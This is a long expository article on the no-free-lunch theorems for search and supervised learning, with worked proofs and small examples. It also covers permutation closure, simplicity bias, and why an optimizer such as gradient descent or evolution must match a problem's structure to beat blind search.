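# How structured problems escape the no-free-lunch theorem: deep learning, evolution and claims of convergence

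## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about optimization (searching for the best of many candidate solutions) and machine learning (predicting new cases from known ones). Roughly, all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. On that average, an elaborate optimizer finds good solutions no faster than blind search, and a trained learning algorithm answers new yes-or-no questions no more accurately than a coin flip.

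The theorems are correct, but experience seems to contradict them. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps that reduce its errors, produces networks that recognize faces and write software. Nobody has produced such networks by choosing parameters at random. Evolution produced eyes and wings through mutation and selection. The usual explanation is that real problems have structure, which is lost in an average over all problems. Whether that explanation works depends on exactly what the theorems assume.

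### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set X of candidate solutions, called the search space, and a finite set Y of values. An objective function f assigns a value in Y to each point in X, and the optimizer looks for a point with a high value (or a low one, when minimizing). With |X| points and |Y| values, there are |Y|^|X| possible objective functions.

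At each step, the optimizer picks a new point, and its only information about f is the list of points it has already evaluated and their values. Many practical optimizers return to old points, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. These include every new point a hill climber evaluates when it checks all the neighbours of its current position before moving to the best one. Performance can be any quantity computed from the sequence of values seen, such as the best value so far, but the theorem does not cover running time.

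The theorem's requirement of finiteness is a minor restriction in practice, since a digital computer stores even a real number in 32 or 64 bits. But according to *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), classes of continuous functions cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and some algorithms do beat others on average over those classes.

A compact statement of the theorem appears in Igel and Toussaint (2004), *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. For any two optimizers a and b, any number of evaluations m, any performance measure c and any score k,

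Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

where both sums run over all objective functions f. Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of m values that a encounters on f, and δ equals 1 when its two arguments agree and 0 otherwise. Each side is therefore a head count: as many functions give a the score k as give b the score k. This is stronger than equal averages, because the whole spread of good and bad results is the same for both.

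The theorem follows from counting functions. Suppose an optimizer encounters the values y₁, y₂, …, yₘ in that order. It picks its first point before seeing any values, so that point is the same for every f, and f must take the value y₁ there. That value determines the second point, where f must take the value y₂, and so on. After m steps, the sequence has fixed f at m points and left it free at the remaining |X| − m, so exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions produce it. The optimizer's rule affects which points are fixed but not how many. Across all functions, every optimizer therefore encounters every possible sequence equally often, so any score that depends only on the sequence has the same average for every optimizer. Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on m and extend the proof to optimizers that choose their points randomly.

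An optimizer that beats random search on some set of functions therefore loses to it on the rest by the same total amount. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that even when the goal is to find low values, an algorithm that walks downhill does no better, averaged over all functions, than one that walks uphill.

One can check this by brute force when the search space is tiny. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) tested all 24 fixed orders of visiting four points on all 16 functions that give those points values of 0 or 1, and the results agreed with the theorem. A smaller case fits in a table. Three points lie in a row, and the objective function assigns them the values 0, 1 and 2 in any order, which makes six possible functions. Two searchers look for the point with the value 2. Both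 begin at point 1 and stop if they find the 2 there. Otherwise, one tries the neighbour, point 2, and the other tries the far end, point 3.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Evaluations, neighbour first | Evaluations, far end first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Reacting to what one has seen does not help either. A searcher that goes to the neighbour after finding a 0, and to the far end after finding a 1, needs 3, 2, 2, 3, 1 and 1 evaluations, which again averages 2. (These six are only part of the 27 functions from three points to three values. The averages still agree because the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it still contains every member after one shuffles the points in any way.)

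Igel and Toussaint give the general formula. If n of the |X| points are optimal, and all placements of them are equally likely, any non-repeating optimizer needs on average

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1)

evaluations to reach one of them. For the table this is (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2. One way to see where the formula comes from is to line up the points in the order of visiting: the n optimal ones cut the other |X| − n into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the optimizer has to get through one stretch and then take one more step. With a million candidates and a single best one, the average is about 500,000 evaluations for every optimizer there is. With nine equally good ones it is about 100,000.

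### The theorem for learning

In supervised learning, the learner must guess a whole function f from examples. X is now the set of possible inputs, f gives each input its correct answer, and each example is an input with its answer. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learners, as many target functions favour one as favour the other, in a suitably weighted sense.

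The simplest proof is again a count, which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) set out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* for n inputs and k possible answers. After m examples, k^(n−m) functions still fit the data. For any input outside the examples, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible answer. The data have ruled out many functions, but those that remain are evenly split among the answers on every new input.

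Their illustration uses functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. The task is to predict f(0) from three examples, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit the examples, with about 15 quintillion for each of the 19 possible values of f(0). Almost anyone would guess 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also matches all three examples and gives f(0) = 9.

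The tie between learners holds only for unseen inputs. A learner can always get the training inputs right by memorizing them, so Wolpert measures off-training-set error, the error on inputs that do not occur in the training data. The search theorem excludes revisited points for the same reason. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which bowls of oatmeal are either tasty or not and differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of bowl. If the learner has tasted six, four labellings of the last two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its error averaged over the four labellings is one half.

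This equality holds even for perverse methods. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose among learning algorithms, tests each one on data held back from its training and picks the one that does best. Wolpert considers anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst, and finds that it is just as good when averaged over all target functions. The result requires a loss function like the zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as one error and each right answer as none. Under some other loss functions, one method can outperform the other.

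Most of learning theory instead measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data. Wolpert denies that its standard guarantees carry over to unseen inputs, even when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples. The guarantees hold the function fixed and average over data sets, whereas the learner has one data set and does not know the function. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about the problem distribution P(f), the probability that each possible function is the one the learner will face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure that off-training-set error is the more natural measure. If the answers are noisy, the learner still has something to estimate even at an input it has already seen.

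A different theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, has the same name. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it. For any learner that answers yes-or-no questions and is trained on fewer examples than half the number of inputs, there is a task that some function answers without error but on which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error rate above 1/8.

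The proof picks 2m inputs, makes them equally likely, and considers every way of labelling them. For any input the learner has not seen, the labellings form pairs that differ only at that input. Both labellings in a pair yield the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for that input and is wrong under exactly one of them. Its error on unseen inputs therefore averages one half. Since at least half of the 2m inputs are unseen, its total error averages at least 1/4, and it must do at least that badly on some labelling.

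This is a worst-case result, and its error includes inputs the learner has already seen. For every learner, there is a task that it fails and another learner masters, but this does not mean that any two learners perform equally well on average. The bad case is also rather special. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) identifies it as one where inputs are spread uniformly over the whole space and learning requires a training set at least half as large as the space. The paper also mentions the frequent objection that real data do not look like this.

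### Inductive bias and incompressible functions

If the data leave the vote tied, something other than the data has to break the tie. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions to others that fit the same data equally well. It may be an explicit assumption or a side effect of how the algorithm works. Anyone who answered 0 in the example above used an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute much of what Wolpert concludes from the theorems. They consider the theorems' valid lesson to be that any procedure that maps data to conclusions, with no other input, must have an inductive bias, and that this bias will make it fail in some situations where another procedure would succeed.

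The same goes for natural selection in the toy model of Ebtekar and colleagues. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that assigns every number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Each day they all receive the same input, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days, all survivors agree on the three inputs tested. But if the population began with every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 answers a new input correctly on the fourth day, the same rate as guessing.

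Simplicity is the bias that people most often propose, and it is usually made exact with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A very short program can output a string of a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, and the bound halves with each further bit of compression.

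The same count applies to functions. A function that gives each point the value 0 or 1 can be written as a string with one bit per point, so with 20 yes-or-no features the string is 1,048,576 bits long. Nearly all such functions therefore have no description much shorter than the full list of their values, and no overall pattern that an optimizer or learner could use to predict some values from others. These functions dominate the average in the no-free-lunch theorems. Two optimizers can perform very differently on a single function with a short description even though their averages over all functions are equal. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the choice of description language matters, because a suitable language can make any preference look like a preference for short descriptions. However, the count is the same in every language.

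### The reply from structure

Critics objected to the uniform average early on. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, started from the premise that real-world learning tasks differ from the set of all possible tasks in ways that make the law inapplicable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging uniformly over all functions in effect assumes that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified this assumption.

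Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions, not as a description of real problems. He wrote as early as 1996 that non-uniformity is why some algorithms do better in practice, but he denies that non-uniformity alone favours any particular algorithm. Wolpert and Macready say that someone must know the structure and the algorithm must reflect it. They express performance as an inner product of the optimizer and the problem distribution, so it depends on how well the two match. A highly non-uniform distribution can still favour functions on which a given optimizer does badly.

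A reply that meets this point needs more than the observation that the world is not random. In full it runs:

1. Real problems do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible objective functions.
2. Their structure has particular features, for instance short descriptions, or similar values at neighbouring points.
3. A given optimizer, such as gradient descent or evolution by mutation and selection, suits those features.
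4. Therefore that optimizer does better than blind search on real problems.

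## Which problem distributions break the theorem

Real problems do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible objective functions, so the first premise is true. Jansen (2012), in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, considers the functions that give each string of 40 bits a whole number from 0 to 255. Java programs of up to a gigabyte could compute fewer than one in 10^(2 trillion) of these functions. Nobody could write down a typical one, so nobody would need to optimize it.

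But the premise is too weak to break the theorem, because optimizers also perform equally well on average over many smaller sets of functions and under some very uneven distributions.

### The exact condition

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem in 2001. Suppose an optimizer faces a function from a set F, and every member of F is equally likely. Then all optimizers perform equally, on every performance measure and after any number of evaluations, if and only if F is closed under permutation. The set of all functions is closed under permutation, so the original theorem is a special case. The six functions in the table above also form a closed set.

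The proof that closure produces a tie gives each function a partner. Given two optimizers a and b and a function f in F, we run a on f until it has visited every point, and list the values in the order a finds them. We then build the partner by putting the first value at the point b visits first, the second at the point b visits next, and so on. The partner is a shuffled copy of f, so it belongs to F, and b finds the same values on it, in the same order, as a found on f. No two functions share a partner, because a complete run reveals the whole function. Every score therefore occurs equally often for a and for b.

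For the converse, suppose F contains f but lacks one of its shuffled copies, g. Let optimizer a visit the points in a fixed order, and let optimizer b visit them in the order that produces the same list of values on g as a produces on f. Suppose that exact list scores 1 and any other list scores 0. Then a scores 1 on f, while b scores 0 on every function in F, because it could score 1 only on g. The two optimizers therefore perform differently on F.

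The simplest set that is not closed contains a single function that takes at least two different values. On that function, an optimizer that happens to start at the best point beats any that starts elsewhere.

Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to any problem distribution P(f). A function's histogram records how many points have each value, so two functions have the same histogram exactly when one is a shuffled copy of the other. They showed that all optimizers perform equally if and only if functions with the same histogram always have the same probability.

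We can prove this by grouping the functions by histogram. Each group is closed and its members are equally likely, so the sharpened theorem gives a tie within every group, and therefore also in the weighted average over all groups. If instead f and its shuffled copy g have different probabilities, the two optimizers from the previous proof no longer tie, because a scores 1 with probability P(f) and b with probability P(g).

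The condition puts no limit on how much the probabilities vary from one histogram to another. Suppose each of four points independently has the value 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise 0. The function that is 1 everywhere then has probability of about 0.66, and the function that is 0 everywhere has probability 0.0001. This distribution is far from uniform, but the probability of a function depends only on how many ones it has, so all optimizers still perform equally well.

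Short descriptions are not enough to break the theorem either. A needle is a function that is 1 at a single string of n bits and 0 at all others. Describing one takes little more than the n bits that give its position. But shuffling only moves the 1 to another string, so the set of all 2^n needles is closed under shuffling. If all needles are equally likely, every non-repeating optimizer needs (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find the 1.

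To break the theorem, the first premise has to become more specific: some functions must be more probable than shuffled copies of themselves.

### Are closed sets too rare to matter?

A popular shortcut is to argue that hardly any set of functions is closed. The count itself is easy. A closed set that contains one function contains every function with the same histogram, so it must consist of complete histogram groups. With four points and the values 0 and 1 there are 16 functions, in five groups:

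| Number of points with value 1 | Functions in the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

Each group is either in the set or out of it, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets. The number of non-empty sets of any kind is 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535, so about one in 2,100 is closed. In general the fraction is

(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1),

where C, the number of possible histograms, is the binomial coefficient "|X| + |Y| − 1 choose |X|". It shrinks extremely fast. With eight points and two values, only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed.

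In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint conclude from this formula that someone who cares only about a uniformly chosen subset of all functions can say the theorem does not apply to it, and be right with a probability close to one.

That last condition is a serious weakness because it brings back the uniform average that critics of the original theorem rejected. The average now runs over sets of functions instead of single functions, which is no more realistic. A uniform choice amounts to flipping a coin for every function, so a typical set contains about half of all functions, nearly all of them incompressible. With 20 points and two possible values, for example, there are 1,048,576 functions. The theorem fails only slightly on a typical random set of these, since the average scores of two optimizers fixed in advance would differ by roughly a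 thousandth of the standard deviation of their scores.

The same goes for distributions. Igel and Toussaint point out that a randomly chosen P(f) has probability zero of meeting their condition. But the condition requires exact equalities, so even the slightest deviation violates it. A violation therefore doesn't show whether the resulting differences in performance between algorithms are large enough to notice.

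### Neighbourhoods

Igel and Toussaint note that the absolute number of closed sets grows quickly with the number of points and values, and ask whether these might be the sets that matter in practice. Their answer relies on two assumptions about real problems rather than on the count: the search space has some structure, and the objective functions obey some constraint that refers to that structure.

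The structure can be as little as a neighbourhood relation, a rule that specifies which pairs of points are neighbours. The relation is non-trivial if at least one pair are neighbours and at least one pair are not. For any non-trivial relation, some permutation moves two neighbours to points that are not neighbours. A constraint on how a function behaves between neighbours can therefore hold for the function but fail for a permuted copy of it.

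One of their examples is steepness. Suppose that in some set of functions, the highest and lowest values never occur at neighbouring points. Any function in the set with at least two different values can be shuffled so that its highest point is beside its lowest. The shuffled function is outside the set, so the set is not closed under shuffling. Of the six functions in the earlier table, only two avoid having 0 next to 2. On those two, the searcher that tries the far end first averages 1.5 evaluations, while the one that tries the neighbour averages 2.

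Their other example limits the number of local minima, points whose neighbours all have higher values. Let the points be strings of n bits, and let two strings be neighbours if they differ in one bit. A function can have at most 2^(n−1) local minima, half the number of strings, and the parity function reaches this maximum. The function that returns the first bit has no local minima when n is at least 2, because every string has a neighbour with the same value. But it returns 1 for as many strings as parity does, so some shuffle turns it into parity. Any limit below the maximum therefore gives a set that is not closed under shuffling, because it contains the first-bit function but excludes parity.

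These constraints are easy to satisfy. The neighbourhood can concern just one component of a solution. If a design consists of a material and an oven temperature, for example, it is enough that some temperatures are close to each other. The neighbourhood can also differ from the one the optimizer uses. An optimizer may search by flipping bits while the constraint concerns the whole numbers that the bits encode. The constraint doesn't have to rule out steep functions entirely, because Igel and Toussaint's condition for general distributions fails even if steep functions are only less probable than their smoother shuffled copies.

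This argument is much better than the count because it starts from a property of the problem that one can check. Anyone who believes that small changes to a design usually have limited effects has a reason to think the theorem does not apply.

How much an optimizer can gain depends on how many functions the constraint excludes. Among functions with the values 0 and 1, only parity and its complement, which swaps the two values, have the maximum number of local minima. Requiring fewer than the maximum therefore removes only two of the 2^(2^n) functions, or two out of about 10³⁰⁸ for strings of ten bits. The remaining set is not closed under permutation, but removing two functions gives no optimizer a noticeable advantage.

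### A free appetizer

When a problem distribution violates the sharpened theorem's condition, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of optimizers will differ on some performance measure. The proof finds such a pair by using a measure that rewards one exact list of values, and nobody would use that measure in practice. Igel and Toussaint write that violating the condition creates only the possibility of a "free appetizer", not a free lunch.

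Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1999) argue in *Perhaps Not a Free Lunch But At Least a Free Appetizer* that optimization techniques do differ in efficiency in more realistic scenarios. One way they restrict the functions is by complexity, which they measure by the size of the smallest decision diagram (a flow chart that tests one bit at a time) that computes the function. Their proof that optimizers differ under this restriction covers only a small example.

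Some optimizers have a small advantage on a set of functions that Igel and Toussaint use as an example of one not closed under permutation. The set contains the four functions on four points that have a single 1, plus a fifth that has a 1 at both of the first two points. The task is to find a 1. On the first four functions, every non-repeating optimizer needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 evaluations in total. On the fifth it needs one, two or three, depending on how soon it tries one of the first two points. The best possible average over the set is 2.2 evaluations and the worst is 2.6. Many optimizers still tie, including all those that start at either of the first two points.

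The gain can also be very large. Jansen considers functions of n bits in which each bit and each pair of bits contributes a fixed amount to the value. An optimizer designed for such functions can evaluate the string of zeros, then each string with a single 1, then each string with two, and work out all the contributions by subtraction. It then computes the best string and evaluates it. For 100 bits this takes 5,052 evaluations, while blind search takes about 6 × 10²⁹ on average when there is one best string. Computing the best string from the contributions is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases, but the theorem counts only evaluations. Neither this set of functions nor the one with five members is closed, so the fact that a set is not closed does not determine how large the gain is.

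### Almost no free lunch

In *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001), Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved what they call the almost-no-free-lunch theorem. It rules out the strongest version of the hope that one optimizer could do well on every function anybody is likely to meet, for instance on all functions that a reasonably short program can compute.

Let f be any function that assigns each string of n bits a value from 0 to N − 1. Any optimizer, including one that makes random choices, almost certainly fails on at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions with values from 0 to N. On each of these functions, its probability of finding the best point within 2^(n/3) evaluations is at most 2^(−n/3). Exponentially many of them are barely more complex than f. For example, their shortest program is longer than that of f by at most an amount proportional to n.

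The proof puts a new best value where the optimizer is unlikely to search. For 60-bit strings, the optimizer gets 2²⁰ evaluations, about a million. The proof sorts the strings by their first 40 bits into 2⁴⁰ blocks, about a trillion, with about a million strings in each. The optimizer can visit at most 2²⁰ blocks, so at least one block has at most a 2²⁰/2⁴⁰ chance, about one in a million, of being visited when the optimizer runs on f. The proof changes f only inside that block and gives one string there the value N. Until the optimizer enters the block, it receives the same values as before and makes the same choices. The simplest such change keeps the values of all other strings and adds one instruction to the program for f, to output N when the input is that string. This makes the program longer by little more than the 60 bits needed to name the string.

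Restricting attention to simple functions therefore breaks the original theorem without making any optimizer good on all simple functions. Droste, Jansen and Wegener conclude that search heuristics can succeed only on functions "giving the right hints". Their theorem does not show that people often face functions with a hidden best point. An optimizer that finds the best point of f will usually find that point on the altered function too, where it may be only slightly worse than the hidden one. When the difference is that small, missing the hidden point hardly matters unless somebody needs the true optimum.

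### Repeated points and continuous spaces

Optimizers can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with P(f). Evolutionary algorithms, for example, can evaluate the same point more than once. If these repeats count, random sampling from a million candidates with one best solution takes a million evaluations on average, about twice as many as going through the candidates without repetition. In *Beyond No Free Lunch*, Marshall and Hinton (2009) show that, under their refined definition of performance, methods that revisit points always lose to methods that enumerate them without repetition. This exception does not help evolution or any other sophisticated search, because it only penalizes repeated evaluations, which an optimizer can avoid by recording the points it has already evaluated.

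Auger and Teytaud concluded in 2007 that the theorem fails for continuous search spaces. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009), Rowe, Vose and Wright accept this for the usual, probabilistic version of the theorem, but attribute the failure to the probabilistic framework. They prove a version without probabilities for search spaces of any size, finite or infinite. On a set of functions that is closed under permutation, all optimizers still encounter the same collection of value sequences if they are compared over fewer steps than the search space has points. On a continuous space, that includes any finite number of steps.

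The two positions are compatible. The symmetry exists on the set of all functions, including discontinuous ones, but not on the set of continuous functions, because shuffling the points of a line generally destroys continuity. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) reach a similar conclusion using probability. For functions with second-order moments (roughly, random functions whose values have a finite variance), they find that a no-free-lunch theorem holds only in a few special cases.

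### A recent test on small benchmarks

Sroka looked for departures from the theorem experimentally. The fixed search orders performed equally well across the 16 functions that map four points to two values. Sroka then built two more benchmarks from sums and differences of these functions. On both, average performance fell by about 0.33 on an efficiency scale from 0 to 1, a highly statistically significant drop.

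This is weak evidence against equal performance, because the test compares benchmarks rather than search orders. All optimizers can do worse on a harder benchmark without any of them outperforming the others.

The benchmarks also have a problem. Each sum and difference listed in the paper is, point by point, one of the original 16 functions. In one example, the paper counts three evaluations for the search order 1, 3, 4, 2 on the sum of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), but four on (1, 0, 1, 1), which is the same function. Four is correct, because the function's only 0 is at point 2, which this order visits last. Adding the one evaluation needed on (0, 0, 1, 0) to the two needed on (1, 0, 0, 1) gives three.

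Sroka also sampled functions on larger spaces and found gaps of 22 to 30 percentage points between the best and worst search orders for 30 points. One class contained balanced functions, with about as many zeros as ones, and another contained functions with nearly all their values the same. Membership in these two classes depends only on the histogram of values, so both are closed under permutation, and the search orders must tie over each class as a whole. The gaps in these classes reflect the small samples, about 17 functions per class. The third class, functions whose value depends only on the number of ones in the input, could show a real difference because shuffling the inputs generally destroys that property.

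## Why an optimizer must match the structure to gain from it

When some functions are more probable than shuffled copies of themselves, some optimizers outperform others. The popular reply to the no-free-lunch theorem rests on the assumption that gradient descent and evolution are among the better ones. This assumption needs a separate argument, because a non-uniform distribution over functions that helps one optimizer can hurt another.

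### Performance as an inner product

Wolpert derives a formula that separates what the optimizer contributes from what the world contributes. Suppose optimizer a makes m evaluations, and we want the probability that it scores k. If a makes no random choices, its score on any given function f is fixed. Let D(a, f) be 1 if that score is k, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the probabilities of all functions on which a scores k gives

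P(k | a) = Σ P(f) · D(a, f),

where the sum runs over all objective functions. If a does make random choices, D(a, f) is the probability that it scores k on f. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected performance,

E(a) = Σ P(f) · c(a, f),

where c(a, f) is a's average score on f.

Each sum is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors (lists of numbers) entry by entry and adds up the products. Both vectors have one entry per function. One describes only the optimizer's behavior, and the other, P(f), describes only the world. The derivation assumes that P(f) stays the same whichever optimizer one chooses, so it does not cover an opponent who picks a problem to defeat a particular optimizer.

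Wolpert and Macready interpret the formula geometrically. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the entries of D have the same sum for every optimizer. The vectors of all non-random optimizers therefore have the same number of ones, which gives them the same length and the same angle to the uniform distribution, so they lie on a cone around it. A non-uniform P(f) usually points away from the cone's axis, closer to some of these vectors than to others. The optimizer whose vector has the largest inner product with P(f) is the most likely to achieve the desired score.

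For example, four of the six functions in the earlier table have a single peak: (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The other two, (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1), dip in the middle. If P(f) is 1/4 for each single-peaked function and 0 for the others, the neighbour-first searcher needs (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2 evaluations on average, and the far-first searcher needs (2 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.25. The table also includes a third searcher, which starts at point 2 and then tries point 1.

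| Equally likely functions | Neighbour first | Far end first | Middle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The four with a single peak | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| The two with a dip | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

On single-peaked functions, only the middle-first searcher does better than blind search. The neighbour-first searcher beats the far-first one, but it averages 2 evaluations, the same as blind search.

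More structure can reverse the ranking. Suppose the functions must also avoid putting 0 next to 2, which leaves only (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The far-first searcher is now the fastest, averaging 1.5 evaluations, compared with 2 for the neighbour-first searcher and 2.5 for the middle-first searcher. A single peak and the absence of steep steps favour different searchers here, though both sound like properties of real problems.

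### Why non-uniformity alone is not enough

Let p be the total probability of the four single-peaked functions, and let the functions within each group be equally likely. The neighbour-first searcher needs 2 evaluations on average for any p, and the far-first searcher needs 1.5 + 0.75p. They tie at p = 2/3, where the distribution is uniform. The neighbour-first searcher is slightly better at p = 0.7, and the far-first searcher is slightly better at p = 0.6. Someone who knows only that the distribution is not uniform cannot tell which to use.

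Wolpert generalizes this in a second theorem, which averages over problem distributions P(f) instead of functions. If every possible P(f) has equal weight, any two optimizers again have the same average performance. Expected performance is a sum weighted by P(f), so averaging it over all distributions is the same as weighting each function by its average probability. By symmetry, that average is the same for every function, so the weights are uniform and the original theorem applies. An optimizer that does better than another under some distributions must therefore do worse under the rest by the same total amount.

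This is compatible with Igel and Toussaint's point that under a randomly chosen P(f), optimizers almost never all perform equally well. Some optimizers do better than others under almost every distribution, but which ones do better varies, so the advantages cancel out across distributions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the second theorem only repeats the original problem for distributions, since it gives no reason to weight them all equally. The equal weighting also makes large advantages very rare, as the uniform choice among sets of functions did. The second theorem is therefore poor evidence about real problems. It does establish that P(f) can be non-uniform without favouring the chosen optimizer, and the popular reply depends on P(f) favouring it.

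### Walking downhill and choosing the worst learner

Suppose a hill climber, which moves to the best neighbouring point, and a hill descender, which moves to the worst, both look for high values. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) describes how to build a function that favours the descender by taking one on which the climber does well and swapping the values of its best and worst points.

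Suppose a function counts the ones in a string of 20 bits. A climber, which moves to higher values, reaches the best point, the string of 20 ones. A second function swaps the values of that string and the string of 20 zeros and leaves all other values unchanged. On this function, a descender, which moves to lower values, finds the best point, while the climber still moves toward the string of ones and misses it. If the two functions are equally likely and only finding the best point counts, the two optimizers tie. They tie even though this probability distribution over functions, P(f), is far from uniform and both functions have short descriptions.

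The tie disappears if values close to the maximum also count. On the altered function, the climber still finds strings with the value 19. On the original function, a descender that starts at a string with ten ones never sees a value above 11. The best value seen therefore averages 19.5 for the climber and 15.5 for the descender across the two functions. McDermott suggests that such functions are contrived, which may reassure us that they are rare in practice.

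The same problem arises in learning with anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner that does worst on held-back data. Wolpert showed that it does as well as cross-validation on average under zero-one loss, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any rule that turns data into predictions, and both methods are such rules. Scientists almost universally accept cross-validation, but Wolpert considers it hard to express mathematically what P(f) must be like to favour it.

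A P(f) that favours the perverse choice, anti-cross-validation, is easy to construct. Suppose that exactly four of the earlier eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty, with all such labellings equally likely. A scientist tastes six bowls and then chooses between two learners, one that calls every bowl tasty and one that calls none tasty. If four of the six were tasty, cross-validation picks "always tasty", but neither of the remaining bowls is tasty. Averaged over all cases, cross-validation is right about 29% of the time on the unseen bowls, and anti-cross-validation about 71%.

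This advantage depends on seeing most of a tiny input space. With a million inputs, half of each kind, and a thousand examples, anti-cross-validation would be right only about 50.001% of the time.

Scores below chance also occur with ordinary learners. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) used 256 patterns built from the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Half the patterns were true. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic learner, never got more than 50% of held-out patterns right. The even split may be part of the reason, because holding out one true pattern leaves 127 true and 128 false ones, which tilts a learner towards the wrong answer. The poor scores come from a mismatch between the learner and the data, and cross-validation measures them correctly.

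### What practitioners know about their problems

Practitioners usually know something about P(f). In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The length of a trip is a sum of distances, and swapping two neighbouring cities on the route changes only a few of them.

Because a trip's length is the sum of its legs, some of the traps that would defeat a hill climber cannot occur. In a six-city example of McDermott's, the best trip has length 6 and the worst has length 32. Suppose we swap these two values, so that the formerly best trip now has length 32. Its six neighbours each have length 8, for a total of 48. But together these neighbours use every leg of that trip four times, so their total length would have to be at least 4 × 32 = 128. Therefore, no set of distances can produce the swapped values.

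Wolpert and Macready agree that years of research have produced algorithms that match the travelling salesman problems people care about. They add that it is often hard to work out a plausible P(f), and hard to find the best algorithm even when P(f) is known. *From Performance to Understanding* proposes a more systematic approach: designers describe a class of problems, then identify which parts and settings of an algorithm suit it.

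McDermott disputes that the user has to know the structure. People often get good results from general-purpose optimizers without being able to say what their problems have in common. McDermott argues that these optimizers are already specialized, because researchers kept and varied the methods that worked and dropped the rest. McDermott quotes Thomas English: "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems."

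The inner-product formula has no term for what the user knows, which supports McDermott on this point. Wolpert and Macready demand knowledge because a user who knows nothing about the problem may be lucky but has no grounds for expecting success. Trial and error can produce a match without anyone understanding it, though whether past success justifies expecting a match on new problems is a separate question.

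### Head-to-head differences

Wolpert and Macready point out that two optimizers can have the same average performance even if one sometimes beats the other by a wide margin and never loses by as much, as long as it loses narrowly more often.

They prove this with an example that has three points and three possible values, here 0, 1 and 2. Two searchers each evaluate two points. A searcher scores 2 if it finds the values 1 and 2, 0 if it finds 0 and 1, and 1 otherwise.

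- Searcher A starts at point 1. It moves to point 2 after a 0 or a 1, and to point 3 after a 2.
- Searcher B starts at point 2. It moves to point 1 after a 0, and to point 3 after a 1. Their example doesn't need a rule for what B does after a 2, so let it move to point 1.

Of the 27 functions, B wins by 2 on one and by 1 on three, A wins by 1 on five, and they tie on the other 18. Each method's winning margins therefore add up to 5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses to a rival method has a reason to prefer B without knowing anything about P(f).

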